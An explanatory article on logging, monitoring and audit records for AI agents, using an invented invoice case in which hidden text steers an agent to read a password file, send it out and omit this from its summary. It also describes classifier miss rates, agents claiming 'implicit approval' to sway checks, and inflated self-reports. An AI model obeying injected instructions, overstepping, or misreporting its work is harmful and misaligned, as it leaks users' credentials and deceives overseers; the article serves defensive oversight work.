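# Observability and audit logging for AI agents that read files or call tools

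## What does an AI agent do that can be logged?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, another program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Agents open files, run shell commands, query databases and send messages, usually through the accounts of the person or company that set them to work. Observability is how well someone can work out a system's behaviour from the data it emits. An audit log is a protected record of who did what to which resource, which an organisation keeps as evidence. Banks and hospitals kept audit logs long before there were agents, and many of the techniques carry over. But an agent's next step depends on how the model interprets the last one, so nobody can specify in advance what its log should contain.

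*How tool use works*, developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation, such as reading a file, and supplies the arguments, such as the file's path. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, though sometimes the model's provider runs the tool instead. Every effect an agent has on the world therefore passes through conventional code at least once, and that code can log it. A log can also record what went into the model's choice of action and what came out, but the model's preference for one action over another can only be inferred.

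### The invoice example

The following case is invented, but it fits a pattern that *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes for agents with access to a real computer, in which hidden text in a document steers the agent towards fetching secrets and sending them elsewhere.

1. A bookkeeper asks an agent on an office computer to summarise a folder of supplier invoices. The agent runs under the bookkeeper's own account.
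2. The agent lists the folder and opens the invoices one after another.
3. One invoice contains a paragraph in white type on a white page: an instruction to open `passwords.txt`, which sits in the same folder, and post its contents to a web address "for verification".
4. The model emits a call to read `passwords.txt`, and the harness runs it.
5. The model emits another call, which posts the text of the file to the web address, and the harness runs that too.
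6. The agent delivers its summary. The summary is accurate and mentions neither the password file nor the web address. The passwords still work, for the bookkeeper and now for the attacker.

The white paragraph is a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The agent may obey them as if they came from its user. The passwords are credentials, as are keys and tokens, and anyone who holds a credential gets the access it grants.

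### The path of one tool call

At step 4, the harness has just sent the model the whole conversation, including the text of the bad invoice, and a list of available tools. The model's reply ends in a tool call. The harness checks whether its settings allow the call or require it to ask the bookkeeper first. It then opens the file and sends the conversation to the model again, with the file's contents at the end. In the loop Anthropic describes, this cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

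Some tools are part of the harness. Others are separate programs, which many agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines a call as a structured message with the method `tools/call`, the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier that links the response to the request. The response contains the content and an error flag. A company can also route calls through a gateway, a program that can check and record them.

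A record is possible at seven points along the way:

| Point on the path | What a record there can hold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The wording, the person, the time | Everything the agent did afterwards |
| The exchange with the model | All the text the model received, hidden instructions included, and the call it emitted | Whether the call ever ran |
| The permission decision | Allowed or refused, and whether a person or a setting decided | The outcome |
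| The harness running the call | Tool, arguments, success or failure, result | Whatever a command goes on to do out of the harness's sight |
| The gateway | Each call that passes through it | Calls to tools inside the harness |
| The tool or MCP server | What it did to the file or database | The conversation that led to the call |
| The operating system, network or outside service | The file access or connection itself | The request and the model's reply behind it |

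Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, emits events that correspond to the first four rows: `user_prompt`, `api_request`, `tool_decision` and `tool_result`. All events triggered by a single prompt share a `prompt.id`, and `tool_use_id` links a permission decision to the result of the same call. A refused call produces a decision but no result, so a reviewer who looks only at results will miss it.

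These events can contain less detail than their names suggest. Cowork, a desktop agent that works on a user's folders, is similar to the bookkeeper's agent. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, its events contain only metadata unless an administrator turns on more. With those defaults, the event for step 4 would record that a file-reading tool ran successfully, how long it took, the size of the result in bytes, the bookkeeper's email address, and the path of the folder they had selected. It would not include the name `passwords.txt`, and only its times and sizes would distinguish it from the harmless reads in step 2.

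Records nearer the tool have the opposite gap. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. This is sensible for privacy, but a file server's log can then show that `passwords.txt` was read without showing the white paragraph that prompted the read. A gateway may record even less. Model Context Protocol explains that, in the current version of the protocol, requests over the web carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can route and authorise calls without opening the message. A gateway that reads only the headers would normally log that a file was read but not which one.

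Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's computers. Anthropic notes that these calls have usually finished before the customer's application receives any sign of them. The customer can then still log the call but can no longer refuse it.

### Trace, audit log, monitoring and observability

People use these words loosely, and one stream of events can feed several of them. The read of `passwords.txt` brings out the differences.

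A trace is the linked record of the steps of one run. Developers keep it mainly for debugging, such as finding out why a run was slow or why a step failed. The read appears in the trace as a timed entry, called a span, under the bookkeeper's prompt and beside the model request that produced it. Model Context Protocol (2026) fixed the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so one trace can follow a call from the agent's application through the MCP server to any services that server calls. Deleting traces after a week, or recording them for only a sample of runs, does little harm.

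When an agent opens a file for a bookkeeper, an audit log establishes responsibility by recording the agent, the bookkeeper, the permission used, the file and the time. The entry must be stored where neither the agent nor the bookkeeper can change it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code's local transcript as a plain text file on the user's machine that contains each message, tool use and result. That is far more detail than most audit logs have, but the transcript alone is weak evidence because the agent can run any command the user could run, presumably including one that edits the file.

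The two also contain different facts. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting this sort of data, has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that those fields identify the software that ran, which is what a developer wants, while an auditor needs to know who authorised the agent and within what limits. Claude Code's permission events record some of this information. They distinguish a person's "yes" at a prompt from an automatic approval, but they group automatic approvals from company policy, personal settings and several other sources under the single value `config`.

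Live monitoring means a person or program examines events as they arrive. For example, a rule might raise an alarm whenever an agent on an invoice task opens a file with "password" in its name. The same event could also go into the audit log, but monitoring gives a person or program the chance to act on it before step 5.

Observability is a property of the whole system, including its logging settings. Suppose an investigator who did not anticipate this kind of problem wants to know why the agent opened that file. The investigator can work it out if the available data include the file path and the text of the invoice. If the default settings dropped both, the system is not observable in this respect, even if it exports thousands of events. Auditability further requires enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct the agent's actions, check them against the rules and assign responsibility. This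 comes down to five conditions, which belong with the question of what to record.

### How an agent differs from ordinary software

If the log of a conventional invoice program contains a read of `passwords.txt`, an engineer can find the line of source code responsible. An agent has no such line because the model chooses which files to open during the run. In Anthropic's example of a request to fix some failing tests, the model picks each step based on what the previous one turned up. The same request can therefore lead to different files and commands on different days, and the record of a run may be the only account of what the agent did.

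The text an agent reads can also influence what it does. A conventional program treats the text of an invoice as data, but a model receives that text in the same conversation as the bookkeeper's request and may follow instructions in it. Li and colleagues call this exposure structural, because these agents must keep reading outside material to do their work and can act on what they read with few interruptions. Without a record of what the agent read, a log may not show why it acted as it did.

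An agent also acts with someone else's authority. In step 4, the operating system would correctly record that the bookkeeper's account opened the password file, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the bookkeeper opened it. Attribution means linking an action to the agent, the user and the authority behind it, and it gets harder when several people share one agent. When Claude Code works in a shared chat channel, it uses an identity that belongs to the organisation, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to find out who made a request.

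### Four causes behind the same log lines

An investigator might have only two log entries, a read of `passwords.txt` and an outgoing message with its contents. At least four different sequences of events could have produced these entries, and they require different responses.

It may have been an honest mistake. Perhaps the bookkeeper asked the agent to send the supplier "everything in the folder" and the agent took this literally. Li and colleagues call this harmful misoperation and stress that it can happen without an attacker, when an agent acts on a vague request. The evidence would be in the wording of the bookkeeper's request.

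In the invoice example, the cause is an instruction injected into the invoice. To find it, the investigator needs the text that reached the model shortly before the read, or at least a copy of the invoice as it stood that day.

Someone who steals the agent's access token can call the file server directly, without going through the model or the harness. The server's log would show a valid call from the agent, but the harness's log would have no matching entry. Only comparing the two logs would reveal the theft, though a missing harness entry could also mean that logging had failed.

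The hardest case is an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it. Here, no request for the passwords appears in the user's prompt or in anything the agent read. Investigators can conclude this only by ruling out the other explanations, which requires a complete record of the model's inputs. Even then, a strange mistake may look much the same. The model's written reasoning might help, but it may not accurately describe why the model acted. It may also be missing, since Anthropic redacts the extended reasoning from the model requests and responses that Claude Code can export.

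There are other possibilities besides these four. A malicious plug-in, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate category, can look like an injection if it feeds text to the model, or like a stolen credential if it uses the agent's access without going through the model.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Security engineers sort protective measures by when they take effect. A preventive control stops a harmful act from happening. The standard one is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs. An agent that can only open invoices, for example, fails at step 4. An approval prompt before step 5 is also preventive, if the bookkeeper reads it. A detective control, such as a log or an alert, reveals a harmful act during or after the event. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage.

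The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to validate their inputs and enforce access controls. It only recommends that the client, which is the agent's side of the connection, show the user a tool's inputs before a call and log tool use for audit, so an agent can comply with the specification without keeping a log.

How a user can correct an agent's mistake depends on what went wrong. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic says this does not extend to actions on remote systems. In the invoice example there is no edit to reverse, and nobody can call back the message from step 5. The stolen passwords can still be made useless by revocation (cancelling a credential so that it no longer works) or rotation (replacing it with a new one). Someone has to know that step 4 happened before they can do either on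 purpose, and this is the simplest argument for the log. People disagree about whether this kind of detection counts as protection.

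## What should a user see while an agent works?

Anthropic's Claude Code used to print a line in the terminal for each file it read, with the file's name and the number of lines read. Early in 2026, version 2.1.20 replaced these lines with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and moved the names behind a keyboard toggle (Sawers, 2026, *Claude Code hid file-access data*). The change set off a long argument in February on the programming forum Hacker News, where Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered many of the complaints under the username bcherny.

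Most people who complained wanted to catch a wrong turn early. btown, a chief technology officer, explained that files with "payment" in their names may belong to different parts of a business, and that a hasty prompt sends the agent to the wrong ones at least once a day. btown wanted to check the agent's first choice of files within about three seconds and then get on with something else. Another user, steinnes, often saw what Claude was reading, interrupted it and added context, which saved thousands of tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for). In a separate thread, *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (beardyw, 2026), a commenter worried about an agent modifying files that its user never wanted touched. This worry is the closest to the bookkeeper's problem. At step 4 of the invoice example, the new display would have increased a count by one instead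 of showing the name `passwords.txt`, as the old display would have.

Boris Cherny defended the change on the grounds that agents now run much longer. When Claude Code came out, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes, hours or days. A terminal has little room and sometimes renders slowly, and he argued that users "don't want to drown in a sea of log output" while they look for the tool calls and file edits that matter. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and he reported that most users preferred it.

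That is a good argument for showing less, but not for showing a file count. One user, noodletheworld, objected that "Read 4 files" gives users nothing to act on and that a spinner would work just as well. Another asked what anyone could do with the number, and it is hard to think of an answer. A fair test of any display is what a user can decide after seeing it.

The change was also harder on some people than others. A screen-reader user told Boris Cherny in a reply that a sighted person can skip surplus text, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The old file paths had given this user a usable level of detail, between no information and all of it.

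Anthropic's first remedy was to rework verbose mode, which had previously printed far more. It now shows file paths and search patterns, and users press Ctrl+O to see the model's reasoning and the output of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Many users missed the change because the mode kept its name, and Cherny conceded that Anthropic probably should have renamed it. The change also caused problems for a user whose scripts relied on the old verbose output as a log.

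On 17 February, Claude Code's compact view began to show the current file or search pattern beneath the count while an operation runs, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026). The compact view is still the default. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, which compares Claude Code with Qwen's own agent, lists Claude Code's verbose setting as off by default. Claude Code discards the path when the row collapses, and *Show File in Collapsed Read* documents an unofficial patch written because of this. Someone who looks away and then scrolls back finds only "Read 3 files". Calls to MCP tools also collapse, as in Anthropic's example, "Called slack 3 times".

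### Live paths and commands

A live display lets the user interrupt the agent. This works well for btown's problem, because an agent in the wrong part of a codebase wastes time and tokens gradually, and a user who stops it after a few seconds loses very little. It is a poor fit for the bookkeeper's problem because steps 4 and 5 may run within seconds of each other. By the time a person notices `passwords.txt` and works out what it means, it is probably too late to interrupt.

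Still, the live display may be the only place where the bookkeeper could notice step 4, because with its manual prompts, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or modifies files, but not before it reads them. If the display hides file names, the bookkeeper may lose that chance.

If a display prints the name of every file the agent reads, `passwords.txt` in a folder with forty invoices is one line among forty-one, and few people would read that far. The display could instead group similar files and give a separate line to the first file of a different kind, or to any file outside the folder the user chose. The user would then see two lines, "Read 40 invoices" and "Read passwords.txt".

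Commands are harder to display honestly, because a short command can hide what it will do. If an agent writes a script called `tidy.py` and then runs it, the terminal may show only `python tidy.py`. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that evaluates the script itself in such cases. A person watching the terminal would have to open the file to see what the script does.

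The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification leaves the interface to each application, but recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use and visibly indicate when it uses one. A tool's name only has to be unique within its own server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. If the display omits the server, the user can't tell which company received the query. Applications must also distrust a server's annotations, which describe how its tools behave, unless they trust the server. A label such as "read-only" may be only an unverified claim by the tool's maker.

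### Permission prompts

A permission prompt holds a tool call until the user allows or refuses it. Unlike a live display, it gives the user time to think, which the bookkeeper needs before step 5. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. It also notes that showing a call's inputs beforehand may let the user spot data about to be sent out.

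The question can sometimes come from the tool itself. In the current version of MCP, a server can respond to a call by requesting further input before it completes the work. In Model Context Protocol's announcement, the head of product at Supabase, which runs databases for developers, gives the examples of confirming the price of a new project before creating it and confirming a query that would delete data. The server is well placed to request this confirmation because it has the details of what the call will do.

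The problem with permission prompts is that users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's engineers first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They evidently read plans, although many of those rejections may reflect taste more than a sense of danger.

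Familiarity probably explains part of the difference. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison in an interview that when Claude Code was new, she read every permission prompt very carefully and often said no. A developer who faces dozens or hundreds of prompts a day is unlikely to keep that up.

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both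 would have blocked 943.

This result is somewhat less convincing because the testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and because Anthropic published it in support of a change to its product. Real users may be more careful. The trend within sessions is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Boredom with a paid task could explain some of that drop, but real users who approve commands all day would get bored too.

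Many users have also turned off approval prompts, at least in part. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

Even an attentive user needs a prompt that contains enough information. If the prompt at step 5 asked only whether to allow a web request, it would be useless to the bookkeeper, who needs to see the address and the passwords in the outgoing text. Anthropic addressed one version of this problem in its list of recently blocked calls, from which users can approve calls. Since 30 October 2026, users have been unable to approve a call from the list if they cannot read it in full, including when it is too long for the terminal window.

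### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking users for approval less often. In March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a classifier makes most of the approval decisions. The mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

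Anthropic explains that auto mode works at two points. When the agent reads a file or web page, a separate program scans the content for injected instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the result reaches the agent. When the agent tries to act, a classifier checks the call in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking, and the second is a slower check, with written reasoning, of whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the contents of the files.

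In the invoice example, the scan might catch the white paragraph. If it didn't, the agent would read `passwords.txt` without a check by the classifier, because file reads are on a fixed list of exempt operations. The classifier could intervene at step 5. Anthropic discusses almost the same case, in which a file tells an agent to post secrets to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can detect that the user did not ask for this.

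Anthropic reports that the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. That 17% is only about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

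Anthropic's engineers said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping prompts and arguably a step back for those who read each one carefully. The experiment with the testers suggests that few people read prompts that carefully. Anthropic later examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two sets of sessions may differ in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

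When an automatic check replaces some permission prompts, a user most needs to see which calls it refused. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps a list of recent refusals, from which the user can retry a call. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual prompts. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten includes a refusal, which is few enough for a person to review. Seeing no refusal calls for more care, because the check may have failed to answer. Until Anthropic added a notice on 3 November 2026, the main view showed nothing when the check failed to answer about a subagent's call.

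### The agent's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and an agent can display that reasoning or a summary of it. Several people in the February threads used this reasoning to correct false assumptions before the agent acted on them. Claude Code now hides it by default in interactive sessions. According to *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation, a collapsed stub appears in its place, and the `showThinkingSummaries` setting restores the summaries.

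One of those users, trb, often saw the model write that it needed to look for several things to understand a problem, and then not look for them. trb valued this as a cue to step in. It also shows the limits of displayed reasoning, since anyone who read only the reasoning would have believed that the agent had done the searches.

An agent's reasoning can also persuade the person reading it. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because an agent might write that the user had "implicitly approved" an action, which could mislead the classifier. In tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. A bookkeeper who reads a plausible explanation just before answering an approval prompt could be influenced in the same way.

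The reasoning is still useful, because Anthropic points out that monitoring it could expose a bad intention behind actions that look innocent. Users have good reason to stop the agent if they see an alarming line, but little basis for approving a call just because the reasoning sounds reassuring.

### The summary at the end

After a long run, the user may read only the agent's closing summary. Products encourage this. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic added the agent's final response to task-completion notifications so that users could see results without opening the full transcript. The summary lets the user decide whether to accept the work or look further.

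An agent's summary of its own work is weak evidence of what happened, because the model that did the work also wrote the summary. If the model misunderstood the task, the summary may repeat the misunderstanding. It may also overstate the result. For example, an agent that has repaired four out of five failing tests might report that the tests are fixed.

A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, as the one in the invoice example did. The injected paragraph could even have included an instruction to leave the password file and the web address out of the summary.

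Anthropic doesn't rely on a subagent's own account of its work. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did before its results go back to the main agent, and Anthropic attaches a warning if something looks wrong. A harness can give a person a similar safeguard by compiling its own list of the files opened, commands run and addresses contacted, and printing it next to the agent's summary. The bookkeeper's list would include one message to an outside address, which is odd for a task that required only reading. The list would still miss anything a command did that the harness could not record.

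### Searchable history

A history lets someone work out afterwards what to undo and, in the bookkeeper's case, which passwords to change. During the February dispute, one developer built claude-devtools, a free program that reads the session logs Claude Code already stores on the user's computer. Sawers says it reconstructs the file reads, searches, edits and tool calls, and separates the work of subagents that the terminal mixes together. Since the data was already on disk, the dispute was about how it was presented.

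Claude Code's own history was awkward to use at the time. A user complained that Ctrl+O showed details for only the last four messages and hid the rest behind another shortcut. Cherny blamed slow terminals and said the team would try showing 10 to 20 messages. Others replied that programmers had solved this problem decades ago with pagers, programs that show a long file one screen at a time.

The main weakness is that someone has to think to look at the history, and a better viewer would not fix that. The bookkeeper has an accurate summary and no reason to be suspicious. The history is also only the local transcript, which the agent could have edited.

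### What to show for short tasks and long ones

One commenter in beardyw's thread suggested that Anthropic had stopped designing for a person watching a single agent and was designing for groups of agents working for long uninterrupted stretches. Both kinds of use exist and need different displays. The following division is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| | One short task, with a person watching | Many agents running for hours |
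|---|---|---|
| By default | Names of new kinds of file, full commands, outside addresses; the harness's list of actions at the end | One line per agent with its task and current state; refused calls; the harness's list of actions at the end |
| On request | File contents, reasoning, full tool inputs and results | The complete history of every agent, searchable by file, command and address |
| As an alert | A read of a credential file; data on its way to an address the user never mentioned | The same, plus repeated refusals, a check that gave no answer, and an agent stuck waiting for a person |

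For a short task, the default display should help the user steer, so it should prioritise actions the agent is taking for the first time. The agent should prompt the user to review its plan at the start, because users do read plans. Prompts for individual actions should be rare enough that people still read them, so the agent should reserve them for actions the user cannot reverse, such as sending data out.

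Nobody can follow the file paths of twenty agents at once, and a prompt stops the work when nobody is there to answer it. In November 2026 Anthropic added a setting that refuses any call that would otherwise wait for a person and lets the agent carry on. Even a sensible prompt can disrupt unattended work. On 3 November Claude Code began to ask before a web or shell call sent the user's account email address to the network. Six days later Anthropic narrowed the check to one kind of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop there.

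## What must be recorded, and where, to reconstruct what an agent did?

Nobody watches an agent that runs overnight, so anyone who investigates the run later depends on its records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what those records must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict. The verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part depends on one condition, and if any condition fails, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

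### The five conditions

An auditor must first be able to recover the actions. Nian and colleagues measure this by coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action. If the bookkeeper's folder holds 40 invoices, the agent takes 43 relevant actions: one folder listing, 40 invoice reads, the read of `passwords.txt` and the outgoing message. Suppose the log records the tool's name and the time for each action, but no file path, address or result. Coverage is 43/43. If an auditor needs four fields (tool, time, resource and result), fidelity is only 2/4, and the auditor can't tell from this log which files the agent opened.

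Averages can also hide the absence of the most important entry. A log that lacks only the outgoing message has coverage of 42/43, or about 98%, so a company with a 95% threshold would accept it. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to each deployment and give no guidance on setting them.

The log must also cover the whole run, including refusals, retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a company's agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked, a retry with altered content, and a person's approval of the retry. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked around the check. Nian and colleagues measure the share of phases the log covers separately from the amount of activity in the missing phases, because a log that covers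 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand. A phase absent from the log may never have happened, or may have happened without being recorded. Logging the start and end of each phase might settle this, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

The third condition is that someone can check the rules from the log. Nian and colleagues limit this to structural rules, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". The condition does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because checking that rule depends on what the text means.

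Attribution, the fourth condition, requires the full chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. If one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third-party plug-in to call an outside service, logging only the second agent's call leaves the chain incomplete. The bookkeeper's chain runs from the file tool to the agent to the bookkeeper, and it would count as complete without any mention of the invoice that carried the hidden instruction. Nian and colleagues allow for a wider version that maps whose output influenced whose action. The invoice example needs that version because the person most responsible is whoever wrote the white paragraph.

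The last condition is integrity, and the other four depend on it. Nian and colleagues grade it from no protection to append-only logs, then hash-chained logs, in which each entry is tied to the ones before it, and finally digitally signed logs.

The five conditions make a useful checklist, but Nian and colleagues have not formally proved that the list is complete, and they have not yet audited one deployed system against all five. Their evidence that current agents fall short is partly indirect. It includes 617 findings from a scan of six open-source projects with their own tool, but these are security flaws, not missing log entries.

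### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

A program that checks a log against a rule can return one of three answers: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues write the third answer as ⊥ and prove a proposition about when it must occur.

Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *S* be the set of steps in the run whose records could help decide the rule. If *S* is not empty and some field in *F* is missing from the records of every step in *S*, then the answer is ⊥. This follows because the rule can be decided only if each field in *F* can be recovered from at least one step in *S*.

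Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that a developer who leaves one field out of the log's format disables every rule that needs that field. Logging more events doesn't help. For example, suppose the rule is "no outside request after reading a confidential file", and the company's list of confidential files includes `passwords.txt` but no invoices. Here are three entries from the invoice example in two versions of the log.

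| Time | Log without file paths | Log with file paths |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | Read a file, 48,210 bytes | Read `invoice-17.pdf`, 48,210 bytes |
| 10:14:07 | Read a file, 212 bytes | Read `passwords.txt`, 212 bytes |
| 10:14:09 | Sent a request to an outside address | Sent a request to an outside address |
| Answer | Undecidable | Violated |

The log on the left could have come from a violation or from an innocent run in which the second file was a short text invoice. An investigator who still has the folder could look for a 212-byte file and make a good guess, but could not be certain. Recording a fingerprint of the file's contents, a short value calculated from them that changes if they change, would work as well as recording the path if the company had fingerprinted its confidential files beforehand.

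Besides the path, an auditor checking the rule needs the destination, the order of events, and the list of confidential files as it stood at the time. If somebody adds `passwords.txt` to the list after the theft, an auditor who uses the new list will find a violation even though the rule didn't yet cover that file.

The proposition treats the required fields as fixed for each rule, so it can return ⊥ even when the log is enough to decide the rule. If the agent read forty files and sent nothing anywhere, the rule holds whatever the files were, as long as the log of outgoing requests is complete. The proposition would still return ⊥ if the log had no paths. It also cannot show that a rule is decidable. If the log has the path for forty reads and lacks it for one, the proposition does not apply, because the path is no longer missing from every step. The rule may still be undecidable, because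 the unnamed file could be the confidential one.

Nobody can repair such a gap afterwards. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover some information from agents' output when the usual logs are gone. Their method adds faint statistical patterns to the text that each agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens to the right agent. But this is another form of recording, because someone has to set up the patterns in advance. It also can't show which files an agent opened, only which agent wrote a passage.

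### The records for the invoice example

The table below gives full records for the three calls that matter. Every value in it is invented.

| Field | Read of the bad invoice | Read of the password file | Outgoing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:05.120 | 10:14:07.480 | 10:14:09.905 |
| Run and call number | Run 83, call 18 | Run 83, call 19 | Run 83, call 20 |
| Parent step | The bookkeeper's prompt | The bookkeeper's prompt | The bookkeeper's prompt |
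| User | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper |
| Agent | Invoice agent 2.3, plus the model's version | Same | Same |
| Tool | File reader in the harness | File reader in the harness | Web tool in the harness |
| Arguments | `invoice-17.pdf` | `passwords.txt` | The web address; fingerprint `7be0…` of the text sent |
| Resource | `/accounts/invoices/invoice-17.pdf` | `/accounts/invoices/passwords.txt` | The server's name and network address |
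| Result | Success; fingerprint `a41c…`; copy stored separately | Success; fingerprint `7be0…` | Success; the server accepted the message |
| Rule applied | Allow reads in the chosen folder | Allow reads in the chosen folder | Allow web requests |
| Decision | Allowed by a setting | Allowed by a setting | Allowed by a setting |
| Approval | None requested | None requested | None requested |

The time field has to establish the order of events, since the rule contains the word "after", but clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the two seconds between these calls. A counter helps, but Anthropic numbers Claude Code's events from zero each time the program starts, so a later event in a resumed session can carry a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the counter only to break ties.

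A step's parent is the step that started it, and all three calls have the same parent. Claude Code's traces follow the same pattern and place a subagent's calls under the call that started the subagent. This structure groups the calls correctly but doesn't show that the invoice led the agent to read the password file. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that logs of agent runs rarely state such dependencies, so someone has to reconstruct them. Their program links a call to an earlier one if its arguments contain an identifier, such as a file name or web address, from the earlier call's result.

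In the invoice example, this method would work well for the outgoing message, because its web address appears only in the bad invoice. The source of the read would be less certain, because the name `passwords.txt` appears in both the white paragraph and the folder listing, so the program would find two possible sources. Wu and colleagues keep exact matches separate from weaker guesses so that a reader can check both. They have labelled 234 dependencies by hand in ten runs to test the method, but the full evaluation is still under way.

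This kind of matching needs the text of the invoice, because a fingerprint can confirm that a stored copy is the one the agent read but can't be searched for a web address. It is sensible to store a full copy of outside material that the agent reads, but only a fingerprint of the password file, because a full copy would put the passwords into the log as well. The fingerprint `7be0…` appears in both the result of the read and the arguments of the message, which is strong evidence that the agent sent exactly what it had read. If the agent had reformatted the text or added a word, the fingerprints would not match.

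The argument and the resource can differ, because the argument is the name the agent supplied and the resource is what the computer opened. If `notes.txt` is a link to `passwords.txt`, a log that keeps only the argument won't show that the agent opened `passwords.txt`.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a fuller design for the user and agent fields. Each run's record begins with the versions of the agent, model and prompt, followed by who delegated the task, by what mechanism and with which permissions. In the paper's example, an agent investigates a database failure, and its chain of authority runs from an automatic incident trigger through an engineering team to the agent. The record also lists the reference passages that entered the model's input, not everything the agent could have looked up.

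The last three fields record who allowed the call, which the bookkeeper's employer will want to know. The entry "Allow web requests" should identify a particular version of the settings, so that an auditor can find out who wrote the rule and when. If a person approved the call, the record should include what the approval prompt displayed, which may not have been the whole call. Every field also needs a way to distinguish "none" from "not recorded", because a blank approval field could mean that nobody was asked or that the harness failed to save the answer.

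### Five places to record

What a record contains depends on where it is made, and this is clearest when an agent runs a script. Suppose the agent in the invoice example, instead of using the file reader, writes and runs a short script, `summarise.sh`, that reads `passwords.txt` and posts the contents to the web address.

| Place | What it records about the script | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
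| Harness trace | The call that wrote the script and the command that ran it | The read and the message inside the script |
| Gateway | Nothing, if the script connects to the web directly | Direct connections and the harness's own tools |
| Operating system's file audit | The read of `passwords.txt`, with the program and account | The bookkeeper's prompt, the hidden instruction and the message |
| Target service's log | The message, but in the attacker's own log | The local read and the reason for the message |
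| Comparison of final and starting state | The new file `summarise.sh`, unless the script deletes itself | Reads, messages and anything since reversed |

The harness trace is the best record of what the agent intended, because it can hold the conversation alongside each call. It can also hold the text of a script the agent wrote, if the settings save the arguments of the call that wrote it, but it can't confirm what the script did when it ran. Claude Code partly fills this gap. When tracing is on, it passes an identifier to each command it starts, and a program that supports the tracing standard can use the identifier to attach its own records to the same trace. An attacker's script would ignore the identifier and add no records to the trace.

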